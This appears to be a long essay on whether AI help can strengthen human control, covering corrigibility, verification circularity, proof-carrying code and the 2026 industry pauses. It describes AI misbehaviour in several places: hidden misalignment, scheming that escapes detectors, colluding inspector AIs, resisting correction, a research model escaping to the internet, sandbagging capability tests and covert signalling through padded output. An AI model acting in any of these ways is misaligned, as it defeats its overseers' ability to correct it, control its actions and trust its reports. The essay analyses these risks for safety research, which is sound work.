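Jeremy Gillen disputes the basin itself in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares the developers of corrigible AI to shipbuilders who can test a new design only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake trials will soon expose leaks and drag, but not what salt and large waves do to the bolts, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. If they only fixed the problems they found on the lake, their ship would pass every trial and then sink in the ocean.

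The storm in this comparison stands for the situation of an AI that has run ten large research projects, made approved improvements to itself, and thought hard about why it acts as it does. By then it may have dropped habits that kept it well behaved in testing, or discovered a desire it previously had no means to pursue. Gillen thinks that developers cannot predict such changes, and that an AI asked to predict them would mostly be guessing too. The usual remedy makes matters worse. Developers train the AI on examples of its bad behaviour until the behaviour stops, but they cannot tell whether they have removed the cause or only the symptom. Once the visible faults are gone, further testing gives them nothing to fix. He is nearly certain that corrigibility produced this way would not survive.

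The toy model can represent his objection if misalignment has a visible part and a hidden part, each starting at 0.01. Repairs halve the visible part every generation, while the hidden part grows by 10%. Total misalignment falls for three generations, from 0.02 to a little under 0.015, and then rises to about 0.07 by the twentieth, when the visible part is practically zero. Anyone who could measure only the visible part would conclude that k was 0.5.

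Gillen's critics in the comments suggested that an AI might begin to notice that it is changing and say so while it still wants help. One of them pointed out that people who lose their religion often do so in stages over years, which leaves plenty of time for a pastor to intervene. Gillen conceded that this could happen, but he expects most such changes to be quick, because an AI that considers the right question can update its beliefs almost at once. Another critic asked why the AI's deeper motives should be uncorrigible. Gillen replied that training leaves them underdetermined, since many different sets of motives would pass the same tests. This argument makes hidden faults plausible but doesn't establish how common they are, and Gillen describes his own estimate of the risk as very rough.

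A commenter on Clymer's post had raised the same problem, arguing that if developers catch an AI planning to deceive them, training against the evidence will probably produce a better schemer. Others proposed keeping some detectors out of training and using them only to choose between training methods, discarding any method whose AIs failed the checks. This puts much less pressure on an AI to fool the detectors, though with enough attempts developers may still select a system whose scheming the detectors happen to miss.

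Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has argued that a corrigible AI could lose its corrigibility without any flaw in its original aim. In his story, an AI devoted to its supervisor learns how much she loves her best friend. It comes to care about the friend too, and resolves to always obey the supervisor unless she tries to hurt him. The exception will probably never matter, but the AI now has a goal that could conflict with obeying her. Wanting to keep its goals stable would not have prevented this, because the AI could not know how a new idea would change its goals until it had the idea, and by then it did not want to change back.

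The researcher debating Byrnes replied that keeping one's goals stable is a skill, and that more intelligent agents should be better at it. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will press some of them, but an adult who knows what the buttons do will not. Byrnes answered that the order of events matters, because an AI might become dangerous before it became good at keeping its goals. He thought a fixed monitor might help, such as a stored copy of the AI's earlier self with the power to undo later changes.

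### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants developers to train AI to be corrigible and nothing else, a proposal he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target. The AI would have no moral values of its own, and it would pursue an aim such as curing cancer only because its operators asked it to. Earlier proposals usually added corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal. Harms thinks this creates a conflict within the AI, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished.

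For the same reason, Harms expects that nearly achieving corrigibility would be less dangerous than nearly achieving human values. An AI with nearly the right values will defend the wrong ones along with the rest, because it would judge that correcting them makes the world worse. A nearly corrigible AI has no such reason to resist correction. Harms therefore expects it to help its makers fix its remaining flaws, which gives his proposal the same basin that Christiano described.

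Byrnes challenges the idea of near-corrigibility with the example of an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it will not cause the extinction of a certain Amazonian frog. The exception would almost never arise, so the AI is corrigible in more than 99.9% of cases. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, so it is outside the basin. Harms's argument works for an AI that is slightly unsure what its operators want or slightly clumsy in helping them, but not for one that has acquired even a single small goal of its own. Nobody knows which of these flaws training tends to produce.

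Gillen also points out that when a person and such an AI design the next version together, only the prospect of the person objecting stops the AI from altering it as it pleases. This gives the AI an incentive to let the person make certain mistakes. To prevent this, Harms's proposal relies on a strict aversion to manipulating people, which would also have to survive training intact.

In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms called his own plan "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing capabilities research would be much wiser. He offers the plan in case developers continue anyway. He also said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal and that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full time.

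### Experiments on inherited traits

Researchers have begun to study a related question, whether a language model passes its traits to another model trained on its output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers also found it in two small models with public weights, from the Qwen and Gemma families.

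This is direct evidence that a trait can pass from one model to the next through data that looks harmless to a human inspector. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method of adapting a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. If that is right, developers who train all of a successor's parameters might not pass traits on this way.

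*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies the case closest to the toy model, a chain in which each model's output trains the next. Developers already create such chains deliberately when they generate training data with earlier models, and accidentally when they collect web text that models have partly written. The study tracks a single trait through filters that remove everything related to it. It also warns that a trait may be present but unexpressed when behavioural tests show no sign of it. That supports Gillen's worry about faults that tests no longer detect, although a trait that decays along the chain, even slowly, has a k below 1.

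Christiano's claim about the basin concerns AIs that deliberately shape their successors to suit an overseer, and these experiments do not test it. The teachers in them transmitted a planted quirk without trying to, and the same mechanism might carry a helpful disposition as easily as a harmful one. To test the claim, researchers could give several models known defects in corrigibility, let each design the training of a successor, and then look for the defects in the successors by methods that do not depend on behaviour alone. This would measure k for the systems tested. Gillen could accept a result well below 1 and still expect k to rise once systems could redesign themselves.

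## The objection that the first step assumes what it should secure

Christiano and Clymer both start with an AI that is already close to obedient and ask what happens next. Critics of bootstrapping object that people cannot know when they have such an AI, and that letting it design the controls will not tell them. The objection goes as follows:

1. Only something about as capable as a superintelligence can design controls that hold against one.
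2. A designer that capable could hide flaws in the controls that people cannot find.
3. So the controls are only as trustworthy as their designer.
4. But people wanted the controls because they did not know whether they could trust the designer.

If this is right, the controls give people no new reason for confidence. They might still work, because an honest designer would build good ones. But a dishonest designer's controls would look the same, so people could not tell which kind they had.

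The first premise is not true of every control. A brick wall can hold a prisoner much cleverer than the bricklayer. But people who want AI to help design controls have largely accepted it, since they would hardly need the help if they expected their own designs to work.

### Why people might miss the flaws

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect superintelligence to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people cannot check an AI's plans for flaws in any field where it is smarter than they are. His reasons are that the AI considers options they would never think of and that its plans act on a world they only partly understand. He thinks any plan simple enough for people to check fully would be too weak to stop other developers from building dangerous AI. He also argues that watching the AI's behavior does not help, because an AI that understands its situation can choose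 what people see, including any evidence of how clever it is.

Yudkowsky expects that a second AI used to check the first would collude with it if both were sufficiently intelligent. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the design. The first AI can hide code in the design that would create a new superintelligence to divide the universe between the two of them. The inspector notices the offer and approves the design, and people see only the approval.

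This bribe works only on an inspector that has aims of its own and can understand the offer. A program that checks sudoku grids has no aims and cannot understand an offer, so promising it half the universe would have no effect. Yudkowsky's argument that people cannot foresee the consequences also matters more for a fifty-year energy policy than for a program that only sorts a list.

### Who checks the checker

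Even if people find an honest inspector, they still need a reason to believe that it is reliable. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that the search for such reasons never ends. A proof deserves only as much trust as its checker, and that checker needs checking too. The chain usually stops at a single human, whose brain nobody can verify. A checker cannot end the chain by checking itself, because a fault could make it report that it has none. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can be completely certain that a superintelligence is safe.

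He concedes that people can get as much assurance as they are willing to put resources into, and adds that his own argument is only probably correct. The regress alone is therefore not very damaging. If three checkers make independent mistakes and each misses a certain flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But the circularity objection is about a different case, in which the AI that planted the flaw also supplied the checkers. All three may then miss it every time, and adding a fourth from the same AI will not help.

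Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to turn the regress into a theorem. He starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He applies this to programs that rewrite themselves and derives that no general procedure can decide in advance whether a safe program will still be safe after its next change.

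He then imagines a tower of supervisors, each checking the system below it. A supervisor much simpler than the AI it watches has blind spots where the AI can misbehave. A supervisor powerful enough to have no blind spots is itself a general AI, so nobody can certify that it will stay reliable as it changes. In his view, any scheme in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems fails in one of these two ways.

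The mathematics is less restrictive than this conclusion suggests. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer about every possible program, but engineers can reject any program they cannot verify and ask for another. They will reject some safe programs, which is wasteful but not dangerous. The theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, so it does not cover one that people have prevented from changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can sometimes verify one fixed system, and that a system could stop after each change and wait for a new check. Bootstrapping could therefore proceed one verified version at a time, although he warns that in the worst case each check would take impractically long.

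### A flaw with no trace in the source code

Computer security has a well-studied example of a builder that corrupts its own successors. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Compiler makers often use an existing compiler to translate the source code of the next one.

Ken Thompson showed how to exploit this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He adds two pieces of malicious code to the compiler's source. The first inserts a secret way in when the compiler translates the login program. The second inserts both pieces when the compiler translates a new copy of itself. Thompson compiles the altered source once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes his additions from the source. The source is now clean, but any new compiler built from it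 with the installed one still contains both pieces. Someone could read every line of source for both programs and find nothing wrong.

Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". In a passage reprinted by OSnews, he adds that he could have attacked other programs or even a processor's built-in code, where such a flaw would be almost impossible to detect. He opens his lecture by suggesting that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting any statement that it is clean. If an AI wrote the software, following that advice means trusting the AI, which is what was in doubt to begin with.

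AI developers are already in a similar position. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) warn of circularity at Google DeepMind, because the company uses AI to build and evaluate the systems meant to keep AI in check.

The compiler problem has a solution. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a method that others had briefly described. In the simplest case, a suspect compiler A is supposed to be what A produces from its own published source code. The tester also has a second compiler, T, from another maker, and proceeds as follows:

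1. Use T to translate A's source code. Call the result B. Its machine code will look different from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
2. Use B to translate A's source code again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A does only what its source code describes, A and B translate in the same way, so C is identical to A. If A contains hidden code that copies itself, C will lack that code and differ from A, unless T has inserted the same code. Wheeler formally proved that, under certain assumptions, a match between A and C shows that A corresponds to its source. He also demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler used in industry.

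The method needs the complete source code and a second compiler that can translate it correctly and does not share the hidden flaw. Compilation must give the same output every time, and the computers that run the test must not falsify the result. Someone must also read the source, because a match shows only that the program and its source agree. If an attacker wrote the flaw into the source itself, disguised as ordinary code, the compiler would still pass the test.

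T does not have to be as good as A. It can be slow, old and limited, provided it can do this one job and comes from somewhere else. This counts against the idea that only an equally powerful supervisor can expose a dishonest system. But the method transfers only partly to AI. It can show that a program an AI wrote matches the source code people have read, but it cannot do this for a trained neural network, which has no readable source code describing its behaviour. Nor can people check two AI systems' plans by comparing them bit by bit, because two honest planners would produce different plans. They would need another way to compare the plans, and checkers that do not share the builder's blind spots.

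### Why a reasoner cannot vouch for itself

An AI might instead try to prove that its successor is reliable. Here it meets a limit discovered by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931. If a formal system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later proved a more general result. Let T be such a system, P any statement, and □P the statement that T proves P. Then

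if T proves (□P → P), T also proves P.

T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. Gödel's result is the case in which P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, "if T can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true" means that T cannot prove 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. If T could prove its own consistency, it could also prove 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

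The consequence for AI is known as the Löbian obstacle, after a 2013 report by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that Yampolskiy cites. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent knows that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must also prove in T that whatever T proves is true. T cannot prove this, so the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

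Logicians have found partial ways around this. The agent could reason in a stronger system, which adds to T the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor could approve only one that reasons in a weaker system. An agent that started with a hundred such layers could approve a hundred generations, but the last could not approve another like itself.

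Alternatively, the agent could require the successor to supply a proof for each action and check it line by line. The agent would not have to trust T's proofs in general, but it would have to stay involved in every decision. Another approach uses probability instead of proof. Logical induction, published in 2016 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A reasoner using it comes, in a precise sense, to trust its own later estimates. The method's guarantees hold only in the long run and apply to beliefs, not motives.

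The obstacle is serious for an agent that insists on a general proof, but it does not show that successors are unreliable. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. Similarly, an honest AI and a dishonest one would both claim to be honest. Mathematicians trust arithmetic for reasons outside it, including long experience of using it. People would likewise need evidence about an AI from outside it.

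### Ways out of the circle

One reply is that a trusted program can check what an untrusted AI builds. If the checker accepts only work that meets a written specification, the AI can be clever and dishonest without making its work unsafe to accept on the points specified. Controls can then be more trustworthy than their designer, because people rely on the checker instead. Programs that check mathematical proofs are the main example. People must still trust the checker, the machine it runs on and the specification, which may be the weakest of the three. For instance, a program may provably never write outside its own memory and still reveal a password by how long it takes to answer.

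Other researchers propose splitting the work into pieces small enough for people to check. In iterated amplification, which Christiano helped develop, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants, who may break them down again. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides until the dispute comes down to a point that a human judge can settle. Both methods are meant to let people find a capable designer's flaws.

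Splitting the work succeeds only if every serious flaw shows up in at least one piece. Suppose three clerks each review and approve one of a bank's new rules: managers must authorise large loans, managers may appoint deputies, and any customer may serve as a deputy. Each rule might seem reasonable alone, but together they could let a customer authorise his own loan. If the AI decided how to divide the work, it could place the parts of a flaw with different clerks. An opposing debater might point this out, unless the debaters had reached an agreement like the one between Yudkowsky's staple and paperclip makers. The trusted base therefore includes the human judges, the method of dividing and recombining the work, and the debaters' continued opposition.

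*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, a forum post, proposes first getting simple tools from the untrusted AI. People keep the AI isolated and ask it for narrow programs that they can read and test. If they need a prediction about a physical system, for example, they ask for a simulator and test it on existing data before relying on it. They can also put the original question to a separate copy of the AI that doesn't know about the simulator, and compare the answers. The tools they come to trust help them verify more complicated programs, and so on. The proposal assumes that the AI could hide flaws in a large, obscure system, but not in everything it makes.

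One commenter replied that an AI could write code that secretly does something other than what it appears to do, or exploit a weakness in the program that checks it. The commenter also thought it would be hard to delegate the choice of specification to an unfriendly AI. Even a narrow channel gives the AI some influence. The post suggests letting the AI mark suspicious lines of code without explaining them, but concedes, through an imaginary critic, that magicians also work by directing people's attention. People would still have to trust the isolation, their own understanding of the first tools, and the assumption that separate copies will not coordinate their answers. The post claims only that stacking many such precautions would reduce the risk.

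Developers might also avoid this circularity by starting with systems too weak to deceive them. Each system would design controls only for a slightly more capable successor, so the designer would not need to be about as capable as a superintelligence. Another advantage is that early systems could build checkers that predate the AIs they check. Wheeler lists diversity in time among the ways to make a second compiler independent, since an old compiler is unlikely to contain code aimed at a program written after it. Similarly, a checker built by a weak AI and left unchanged cannot be part of a later AI's plot, though the later AI may still find mistakes in it.

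It is hard to know that the first system is weak enough, and each later step small enough, to be safe. Yudkowsky argues that many problems, including deliberate deception, will not appear at safe levels of capability. If deception emerges about halfway through the sequence of problems, the later half will first appear in systems that may already be hiding things. Tests meant to show that a system is weak are also not yet very convincing. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's evidence only weakly supported the claim that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth to cause severe harm in real use. The trusted base therefore includes the capability tests, which a system could defeat if it were able to underperform on purpose.

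### When the circle is vicious

The circularity is a problem only if flawed work from a dishonest builder would pass the check as easily as sound work from an honest one, because the check then depends on the builder's honesty. If the check would catch the flaw whatever the builder wanted, the circularity is harmless, even if the builder is the system people are worried about.

Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that a builder is dishonest and has planted a flaw. If the work passes a test that the builder designed to let the flaw through, the chance is still 5%. If it passes an independent test that catches nine planted flaws out of ten and always accepts sound work, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The second test is useful even though it is imperfect and the builder is no more honest than before.

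Reading the source code fails this standard in Thompson's case, because the suspect compiler determines what the computer runs. Wheeler's comparison meets it if the second compiler is independent. Many AI proposals would meet it in one part and fail it in another. For example, an AI might submit its work to a proof checker that people wrote, but also draft the specification that the checker uses. If people cannot tell whether the specification leaves something out, they still depend on the AI's honesty, however good the checker is. They therefore have to apply the standard to each part of the trusted base, and again whenever a part changes. A harmless circle becomes vicious if people let a later AI rewrite the checker and cannot independently test the new version.

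## The view that control can grow only if capability waits

Some researchers think AI help can strengthen human control only if developers stop or slow down at a level where people can still check that help. Independent checks take time to build, and the people who rely on them must understand the work well enough to know what to test. If capabilities keep rising, AI systems may outgrow each check before anyone finishes it, and people will have to take more and more on trust.

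Geoffrey Irving takes this view. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, before he co-founded Resolution, a research non-profit. He says the leading companies all plan to train models to have good character, use AI systems to supervise and train others, and monitor them for deception. He thinks this might work but knows of no strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from systems that are still worse than people in important respects. People can usually tell whether such a system has done good work, and correct it if not. Once systems pass human level, they will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors.

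Irving also doubts that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, partly because of DeepMind's Sparrow project around 2022. The team had trained a model to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they trained it to write poetry too, its factual answers remained free of racism, but it wrote racist poems. The team could see the failure because anyone can recognise a racist poem. If a superhuman system designed a new way of training AI, few people could recognise a similar failure in the design.

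He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, but that it might take ten or twenty. He wants governments to slow AI development now, and says they should ideally have started earlier.

### What people would do with the time

A pause by itself only makes the current generation of AI last longer. The next generation's risk, h(t), falls only if people improve their controls during the pause.

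Carlsmith wants the time spent mainly on alignment research, with AI doing much of it. His preferred rules would therefore let safety research continue during a pause and specify what a developer must show before moving up a level. Irving thinks even a few months' pause before a dangerous training run would help, because companies could move computing power from capabilities to safety. They could also use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which a company in a close race would probably reject.

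If development pauses at a checkable level, researchers cannot observe superhuman systems while they wait. Resolution plans to work around this with mathematics and with small experiments that reproduce the problems Irving expects above human level. Even a negative result would be useful, because proof that a training method must fail would give companies a reason to abandon it. But fully testing whether the small experiments predict how superhuman systems behave would require building one, so some of the risk remains when development restarts.

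Waiting also has a downside if a safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and humanity's risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks research could easily cut the risk by that much each year for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. On this reasoning, the right length of a pause depends more on how fast the risk is falling than on how high it is.

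### Leaving alignment to smarter people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold a stricter view. In the institute's 2024 strategy update, which Carlsmith quotes, they say that "humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They would halt AI development and leave alignment to people with enhanced minds, who would have to be clever enough to "never optimistically believe some plan will work when it won't".

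On this view, judgement is in short supply, and AI labour cannot make up for the shortage. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that could solve the control problem would be too dangerous to ask. Enhanced people would be able to check more advanced AI work than humans can now, which a pause alone would not make possible.

Carlsmith's main reply is that this would take too long. Scientists would have to discover how to enhance a brain, produce the enhanced people, and wait while a few of them did the research at the speed of biological thought. He expects that to take more than a decade. The enhanced people might also seek power, and they would probably have to experiment on real AI systems at some point, which would bring back the original danger.

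Copying human brains into computers would avoid some of the delay, because the copies could run fast and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks this technology is far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up the work, and he sees using it this way as a natural plan for people who distrust automated alignment research. They would still rely on AI labour, so the plan is safer only if people can check brain research better than alignment research.

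A 15-year ban could be worth the delay. If it let enhanced researchers cut the risk of catastrophe from 90% to 10%, the risk would fall by an average of more than five percentage points a year, well above Carlsmith's threshold. The stronger objection to the institute's plan is that governments may be unable to keep a ban in place that long, and Carlsmith doubts that they could. He could be right about that and the institute right about AI labour, in which case the ban would collapse before the enhanced researchers were ready, and AI labour would not have helped in the meantime.

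### Whether one pause makes the next easier

Restraint would reinforce itself if each pause made the next one easier or more likely. OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers some evidence that a pause can do this.

In August, after the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI found signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused trial-and-error training of the latest models it planned to release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that this may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model's development specifically over cyber concerns.

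OpenAI first halted a whole class of work, then decided case by case what could restart. Its new monitoring lets it pause a single activity instead. Staff are supposed to do this if an alert suggests a serious breach and they cannot rule one out within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic has built a similar tool, which Fortune (2026) describes as automatically blocking apparent attempts to escape a test environment. These tools remain in place after a pause ends, so the next pause can be narrower.

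Despite the August measures, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, reported the flaws to the software's makers, and resumed training on 1 October.

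This is close to what Carlsmith recommends. The company held back its most capable systems, used AI labour to find weaknesses, and strengthened the controls before continuing. People could also check the agents' findings by testing whether each escape route worked. The evidence that no easy routes remain is weaker, because it comes from OpenAI's own statement and the agents may have missed a route or failed to report one.

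Between countries, restraint could also become easier as each side learns to expect it from the other. Carlsmith illustrates this with a race in which a country believes that building superintelligence first carries a 50% risk of extinction, that letting its rival build it first carries a 60% risk, and that the risk falls to 10% if neither rushes. To see what the country should do, suppose it values a future it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Suppose too that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. These values are invented, and they give the following expected results for the country:

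| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The country does better by waiting if its rival waits, and by rushing if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A pause that both sides keep gives each side reason to expect the other to keep the next one, while a broken agreement makes both more likely to rush. But the country's best choice also depends on how much it fears its rival. If it considers a future led by the rival as bad as extinction, and values a shared future at only 0.5, waiting together is worth 0.45 and rushing alone is worth 0.5. In that case it does better by rushing whatever the rival does. A government that does not believe in the extinction risk would also rush.

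Other problems with a pause also grow over time. Governments can count chips more easily than they can stop people from inventing better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, a limit on computing power would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years just to hold capability steady. Progress made during a pause could also make the next advance more sudden once the limit is lifted. Carlsmith points out that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme under a treaty with no effective inspections, and research on algorithms might be easier to hide. He finds the surveillance needed to rule out such research frightening in itself.

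A change of government could also end an agreement, and a badly designed pause could turn the public against pausing. But the knowledge researchers gain during a pause is much harder to lose, so a series of short pauses might give people steadily better controls even if none of them could last long.

### How long anyone has been willing to wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying AI's dangers on the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that current models are worth studying and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Without halting training, he wants outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and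 finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

Irving recalls arguing with Amodei about this when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew more capable, while Irving expected this to stop holding somewhere above human level. A year or two of careful work on current models might be enough if Amodei is right, but if Irving is right, much of what researchers learn could stop applying at that point, when they most need it.

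*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to admit outside evaluators. But according to the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. In stag hunt terms, each reaction gave the other country a reason to expect its rival to rush.

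In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. By then, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. But he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

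Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. The post accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had disclosed it in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. That wait was longer than any of the training pauses, but it delayed a release, not training. Both companies have promised to admit evaluators, who could make later claims like these easier to check.

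In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts Anthropic's broader strategy of staying at the frontier so that rivals will copy its good practices. He agrees that rivals sometimes do, but says the strategy also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

Other critics think the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver must stop, and he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to about 85. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the rule would add only 12 weeks.

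Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he points out that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down at home would probably not be enough. Dario Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China's government was determined to race anyway, he would restart development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

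## Can proofs remove the need to trust the builder?

How long developers must wait for their controls to catch up depends partly on how quickly people can check what AI systems build. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose a check that stays quick however capable the builder is. They want every program an AI system writes to come with a mathematical proof that it does what people asked. People could then use the program without knowing whether the AI that wrote it was honest.

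### From specification to refusal

The proposal works as follows:

1. People write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. AI may help them notice omissions, but they decide what goes in.
2. An AI writes the program.
3. The AI also writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input.
4. A small checking program, which the AI had no part in writing, goes through the proof line by line.
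5. Computers refuse to run any program that arrives without a valid proof.

Computer scientists call such a program proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula developed in his 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to machines that act in the world. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would fill an order only if it came with a proof that the product was safe. This extension also needs hardware that an attacker cannot modify.

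The checker can be small because it only has to confirm that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, whose checker is only 300 lines of Python. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a proof has 40 steps with two options at each, there are about a trillion candidates. But if the AI can split the problem into two intermediate results that each take 20 steps to prove, it has to search only about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become very good at finding such splits, as human mathematicians are. The way the proof is checked doesn't depend on how the AI found it.

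### A worked example

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on thousands of these tasks. One that is small enough to do by hand is to write a program that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the units first, so 1, 0, 1 means 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. The specification requires the answer to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the two inputs.

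An AI might write a program that adds the way children do on paper. At each place it takes the two digits, a and b, and the carry, c. It writes down a digit, d, and passes on a new carry, c′. The proof begins by showing that

a + b + c = d + 2c′

Since a, b and c can each be only 0 or 1, there are eight cases to check. Now let A and B be the values of the digits still to come, read as numbers in their own right. Suppose the program handles those correctly, giving A + B + c′. Then the value of the whole answer is

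d + 2(A + B + c′) = (a + 2A) + (b + 2B) + c

The right-hand side is the sum of the two numbers plus the carry. When no digits are left, the program writes down the last carry, which is also correct. So the program is right for numbers of no digits, therefore for numbers of one digit, and so on for any length. (The program fills out the shorter number with 0s.) The first carry is zero, so the answer is the sum of the two numbers. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many pairs of numbers to try.

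The example also shows that a proof guarantees only what the specification requires. Without the second condition, a program that always answered 0 would pass. Even the full specification does not limit how many 0s the program may add after the last digit, where they do not change the value. If the program handled secret numbers, a dishonest builder could make it send messages to an accomplice by sometimes adding three 0s and sometimes four. The proof would still be valid because nobody had thought to forbid this.

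### Questioning a stronger prover

Proofs can help with a question if people can state it exactly and the answer has a proof short enough to write down. People can state exactly what it means for a program to read another program's memory, or for two chip designs to always give the same output, but not what it means for an energy policy to be wise. Other questions are exact, but the proofs of their answers may be too long. For example, proving that one player can force a win on a huge game board might require listing a reply to every possible move.

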